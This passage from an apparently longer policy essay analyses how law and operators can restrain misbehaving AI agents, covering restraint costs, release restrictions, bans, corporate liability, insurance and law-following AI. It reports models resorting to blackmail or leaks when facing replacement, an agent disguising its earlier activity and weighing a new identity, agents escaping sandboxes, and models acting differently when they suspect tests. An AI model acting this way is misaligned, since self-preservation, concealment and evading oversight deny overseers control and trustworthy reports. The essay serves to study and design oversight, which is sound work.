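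In the earlier example, the network limit prevented 90 percent of the agent's harm. If the agent turns to other methods that do half as much harm as the ones it has lost, the limit prevents only 45 percent. The total cost rises from 1 million to 3.25 million a month, which makes suspension the better choice because it costs 3 million. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend checking for displacement after every new countermeasure.

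Giving an agent a permitted way to give up may also help when a task is impossible. OpenAI now rewards its models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is closer to rehabilitation than to incapacitation because it changes what the agent tries to do, but it also gives the agent less reason to push against its restraints. It is not a complete solution, since some agents in AISI's test took unsanctioned actions even though they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

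### Acting before the restraint arrives

An AI agent that expects to be restrained might escape restraint permanently by acting first, whereas a burglar cannot avoid prison by committing more burglaries before the arrest. The players in Salib and Goldstein's game have the same incentive to strike early.

An agent that expects a temporary suspension still has some lawful prospects to lose, but one that expects deletion tomorrow has none. Mild, temporary restraints therefore give an agent less reason to act early than permanent ones do.

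An early escape attempt can be less dangerous than a later one. Suppose an agent's chance of escaping is 2 percent now and would be 10 percent in a year. If it thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that its operator will restrain it before then, it has a better chance of escaping if it tries now. Everyone else is also safer if it tries now than if it tries in a year, because the attempt is less likely to succeed. Warning the agent that it may be restrained does harm mainly if it would otherwise never have tried.

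Operators can avoid much of this problem by imposing limits from the beginning. An agent that has never had access to outside systems does not face a date when it will lose that access. An operator that has to add a restraint later can do so without announcing it.

The evidence that AI agents act this way comes mostly from artificial settings. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which 16 models worked in simulated companies and sometimes leaked information or resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. In the real incidents, by contrast, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and AISI attributed its agent's actions to the task it had been given. However, when someone publicly challenged that agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

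### Measuring how dangerous a model is

To apply the cost rule, an operator has to estimate the agent's *h*(*t*), and can use tests to do so. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

Suppose a model encounters 1,000 similar opportunities a month in real use and causes harm valued at 10,000 each time it takes one. The expected harm is 3.9 million a month at Mythos 5's rate and 310,000 at Mythos 5.2's. If suspending either model would cost 3 million a month and no narrower restraint were available, the operator should suspend Mythos 5 and keep Mythos 5.2 running.

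This calculation assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, which may not be true. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose the same share applied to the test with the 3.1 percent result. A model that misbehaved in 1.6 percent of the cases where it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the rest, would have an overall rate of 3.1 percent. If it rarely suspected a test in real use, it could be about as dangerous as Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the low rate alone does not rule it out.

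A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. When Anthropic simulated its most serious incident with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would not do to real people. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows how to correct it.

Tests also miss situations that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict how serious the 2026 incidents would be, partly because the company had never tested a model on an unsolvable task with mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

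A model's behaviour is in one respect easier to predict than a burglar's. A researcher can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which no parole board can do with a prisoner. When Anthropic added hints that an attack was not authorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the situation was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

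### Restricting release

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers undiscovered flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Ho reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

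If other developers follow the trend, withholding such a model delays the danger by roughly seven months. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their software, because *h*(*t*) then falls while the restriction lasts. Otherwise, similar attacks still become possible when the delay ends. The restriction is also easy to relax. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes how the company later opened a successor to corporate security teams, with safeguards and compulsory human review.

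Restricted release also keeps the model from some people who need it for defence. Hugging Face did not join OpenAI's special-access programme for defenders until after the attack. The developer still has the dangerous ability, so the public has to trust the developer not to misuse it.

A more basic objection is that restricted release limits who can use the model but doesn't restrain the agent itself. An approved organisation may run the model with fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer would, and the AISI incident happened at a trusted government tester. Restricted release makes sense against misuse by criminals, but an agent that misbehaves on its own also needs limits on what it can access.

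### Keeping the strongest models internal

Some employees of AI companies want to go further and never release the most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say companies should stop training new models entirely.

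A developer that uses its strongest models only internally keeps them away from criminals and preserves much of their benefit. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The company could also sell products based on such a model without giving customers direct access to it.

But an internal model can still act on its own, and the one that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. An agent inside the company may also be closer to things that would help it escape, such as its own weights and the systems that train its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This objection is persuasive, because keeping a model internal is a reasonable response to misuse but a poor one to an agent that might seek a very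 large gain for itself.

Stopping training would prevent the dangerous abilities from arising, so nobody would have to contain them. It would also give up the discoveries that future models could make, and a single company that stopped would leave AI development to its competitors. Anthropic says it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace, which would reduce the second problem.

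### Banning development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose such a limit by law. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not passed. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, which far surpasses people in almost every field, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

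The argument for a ban is strongest if the first serious offence could leave no chance to respond. Under a ban, officials would not have to predict which model is dangerous, and it would matter less if models behaved differently when they detected a test. No superintelligent agent would exist that could foresee being restrained and act first. Because the law would bind every American developer, a company that obeyed it would not lose business to a domestic competitor.

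A ban also sacrifices the most, because it eliminates the benefits of harmless systems along with the dangers of harmful ones. If a ban would forgo 2 trillion of benefits and a catastrophe would do 100 trillion of harm, the ban is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence. Congress could repeal the law later, but repeal would not undo the harm to patients who had gone without a new medicine in the meantime.

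The definition of "precursor" is crucial. The Reason article argues that the bill would cover AI already in use, which would produce an enormous number of false positives. It also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most existing services alone, and it is easier to defend as a restriction on a dangerous activity if inspectors can tell that activity from ordinary programming with AI tools.

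Foreign developers could still make up for some of the lost progress towards dangerous systems. If they made up for half of it, the ban would prevent at most half of the danger, while the United States would lose all of the banned services. An international agreement could reduce this effect, but only if its members could check each other's compliance.

A legal ban on training a model also does not physically prevent anyone from training one. To do that, the government would have to control the chips or data centres that training requires. Without that control, the ban works only if its penalties deter companies and their executives.

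## Deterring the people who build and run the agent

A company that builds AI agents has assets that a court can seize, and its executives can go to prison. A state could therefore aim its threats at them, and rely on filters, network limits and suspension to control the agent. If the company has to pay for any harm its agent does, it has a reason to install these restraints itself.

### Punishing the AI or a person

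In 2015, Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. An art project gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online marketplace, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* to ask what criminal law should do if nobody behind such a program is to blame. They imagine a program that buys course materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die, although the developers had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

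Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing the AI itself is not justified, though they think it could have some value as a deterrent and as public condemnation. Courts would have to treat the AI as a legal person and invent a machine equivalent of a guilty mind. Legal persons also tend to acquire more rights over time, as corporations have. Modest changes to the laws that apply to people would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

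They suggest making it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, or to fail to design, test and monitor it responsibly. For cases like the Harvard program, the law could also designate a "Responsible Person" for each AI. For a commercial product, this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, developer or user, in that order. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the AI and could be convicted only of neglecting that duty. If a company owns the AI, the person would have to be an executive, so that the company could not nominate a junior employee to take the blame.

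### An offence of failing to prevent harm

When Abbott and Sarch wrote, no high-profile case had involved a crime by an AI with no culpable human behind it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) responds to the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fits what happened, because an AI is not a legal person and corporate guilt usually requires a human with a guilty mind.

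Under Slabe's proposed offence, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The system need not have known or intended anything.
2. The company developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

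The British model is section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version requires only harm, not an underlying crime, so prosecutors would not have to show that an AI's behaviour meets the definition of fraud or hacking.

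American law has related precedents. In 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. Such officers could be guilty without taking part in the violation or knowing about it, unless they had been powerless to prevent it. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully neglect its safeguards against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024.

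Making the company prove its precautions were reasonable helps because outsiders would struggle to prove negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a developer can say nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, or blame a user who bypassed the safeguards. Even with the burden of proof on the company, a developer could defend weak precautions by pointing out that the rest of the industry does no better, so courts would have to judge whether the industry's usual practice was itself reasonable.

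Some reformers would allow no such defence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable however careful they had been. Harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed at least $1 billion of property. A developer could not escape liability by showing that its model "acted on its own". Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also favours strict liability.

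Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation but not for serious crimes, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. After a conviction, a court could also restrain the agent directly by ordering the company to withdraw a model or one of its abilities.

### How liability pays for restraint

Suppose an agent would do 10 million of harm a year without restraint. Each layer of restraint, such as a filter or a monitor, costs 1 million a year and halves the remaining harm. In millions a year:

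| Layers | Cost of restraint | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 4.63 |

A developer that pays for all the harm will install three layers, which is also the best number for society as a whole. It won't install a fourth, because that would cost 1 million and prevent only about 0.6 million of harm. The agent doesn't have to understand the threat or care about it, because only the developer has to respond.

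This result depends on the developer paying for all of the victims' losses. If victims recover only half of their losses, the third layer saves the developer about 0.6 million and is no longer worth buying.

A defence of reasonable precautions, like Slabe's, can also lead the developer to use three layers, but only if the court knows that three is the right number. Under strict liability, the developer can work out the number itself. However, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth to them.

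### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose that a developer is worth 100 billion and its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that does 10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 10 billion. But the developer can lose only the 100 billion it has, so its expected loss is 100 million.

A safety programme that halved the risk would prevent 5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only 50 million. If the programme cost 1 billion, it would be well worth the money for society, but the developer would spend far more than it saved. The developer therefore behaves as if the catastrophe were one-hundredth of its real size. If the possible harm doubled to 20 trillion, the developer's incentive would not change. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, any further harm is irrelevant to its finances.

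The same limit applies when a company is tempted to take a risk. Suppose the developer would earn an additional 5 billion by releasing the agent early, before making it safe. It would accept the one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, because its expected loss is still about 100 million. Liability would deter it only if the chance of catastrophe were about 5 percent or more.

A lead over every competitor might be worth 200 billion, which is more than the developer could lose today. If a court could not recover that gain, perhaps because shareholders have already received it or the developer's leaders want something other than money, no fine would deter the developer.

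Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks the race to lead the field distorts companies' decisions at least as much as their limited assets do. Trout estimates that a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers would cover, could bankrupt several AI start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Yet Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold that much in cash. Many industry leaders seem to believe that the winner will decide humanity's future, which is a prize no fine can outweigh.

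This argument is convincing for accidents of up to $20 billion. In the 10 trillion example, limited assets matter for every developer, because the harm is several times what even the largest was worth in 2025. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States even more, $16 trillion. It also describes a proposal to make AI companies jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt competitor could not pay. Joint liability would give them a reason to monitor one another, but ten companies worth 100 billion each could still pay only a tenth of the 10 trillion.

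### Charging for the risk in advance

The developer cannot pay 10 trillion, but it can pay the expected harm of 10 billion, so the state could charge it for the risk before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against such catastrophes and charge compulsory fees based on the risk, as estimated by a survey of experts. If the fee were 10 billion, halving the risk would save the developer 5 billion, so the safety programme that cost 1 billion would be worth buying.

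The fee depends on an accurate estimate of the risk. If the experts put the risk at one in 100,000, the fee would be 100 million, and the developer would again save only 50 million by halving the risk. The state could instead fine developers for specific unsafe conduct, such as running an agent without a monitor. Inspectors can check for a missing monitor without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but a fixed list of rules will not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

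Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would collect the money after a near miss. In one of Weil's examples, an AI that runs a clinical trial deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them become ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system that might have done something far worse, so the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share:

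*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate. The last fraction compares this type of injury with the average one, and is high if precautions against the injury would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. If *N* is 10 billion, the victim's loss is 1 percent of the compensable harm, and the last fraction is 1, the victim receives 100 million in punitive damages.

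Juries would have to estimate *N*, judging the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release. Weil suggests that experts could help by testing whether a model is able and inclined to cause particular catastrophes.

A more serious limitation is that near misses may be rare. If one is only 10 percent likely, the damages that follow it must total 100 billion, which is everything the developer has, for the developer to expect to pay 10 billion. If near misses are any rarer, the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges that the method fails for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning.

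Developers might also try to prevent the near misses without reducing the underlying danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem, which is why the formula gives so much weight to the last fraction. Large penalties could discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, and might have been less willing to look if each discovery could have cost it billions. A lower penalty for incidents that developers report themselves would reduce this problem.

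### Threatening managers and licensing firms

Executives can go to prison as well as lose money, and the company cannot serve the sentence for them. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, notes that they allow up to 25 years in prison for officers when negligence causes a death at work.

Punishing unsafe conduct before it causes harm can also deter executives more effectively than waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose an executive would gain 20 million from an early release and regards a prison sentence as equivalent to losing 100 million. If the executive goes to prison only if a catastrophe occurs, and the chance of that is one in a thousand, the expected sanction is 100,000, which is far too little. If skipping a required safety test carries the same sentence and inspectors catch half of those who do it, the expected sanction is 50 million, which is enough.

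Penalties may still not deter an executive who expects to decide humanity's future. But the executive needs engineers, investors and chip suppliers, most of whom have less to gain and want to avoid prison. Threats can deter these people, just as they can deter a suicide bomber's supporters.

A regulator could use licensing to incapacitate a company, prohibiting it from training or running powerful agents until it had shown that its restraints worked. Licensing doesn't depend on anyone's fear of punishment, but it also delays careful companies, and the regulator has to be able to stop those that ignore the prohibition.

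Compulsory insurance can work like a licence, because a company that no insurer will cover is not allowed to operate. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil favours insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, would limit the requirement to catastrophic risks and prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Such an insurer could refuse to cover unsafe practices and would not be racing to release a model. But an insurer with $20 billion at stake has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe does $1 trillion or $10 trillion of harm. The insurer would reduce the largest risks mainly if the precautions that prevented smaller disasters also prevented larger ones.

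Weil warns that strict rules could push developers to countries with weaker ones. Liability also has little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

A third approach is to build agents that refuse to break the law, however large the gain and whether or not anyone would punish them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that benefits the user, so it will break the law whenever the gain is large enough.

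O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on agents without necessarily giving them any rights. For the most sensitive uses, especially in government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. In their example, a prisoner can sue a human warden who unlawfully withholds the prisoner's medicine, but might have no remedy against anyone if an AI warden did the same.

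Some people will want henchmen, so the law would also have to penalise anyone who builds or uses them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest blocking henchmen from large-scale computing infrastructure as well.

The main difficulty is that developers cannot yet reliably give an agent any intended goal, including obeying the law. In the toner-cartridge experiment, Okamoto and colleagues found that overall obedience ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across the twelve models. Neither standard safety tests nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would obey. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents and people violated copyright at similar rates under neutral conditions. When both were instructed to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

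In 96 percent of the more than 6,000 violations that Okamoto and colleagues recorded, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. A monitor could have flagged most of these violations before the purchase went through, and monitors could keep doing so as long as agents continue to reason this openly.

Even a very reliable agent may not be reliable enough when the stakes are extreme. An agent that refuses 99.9 percent of its opportunities to break the law will still take about ten in every 10,000. That may be tolerable for toner cartridges, but not if a single violation could put the agent permanently beyond human control.
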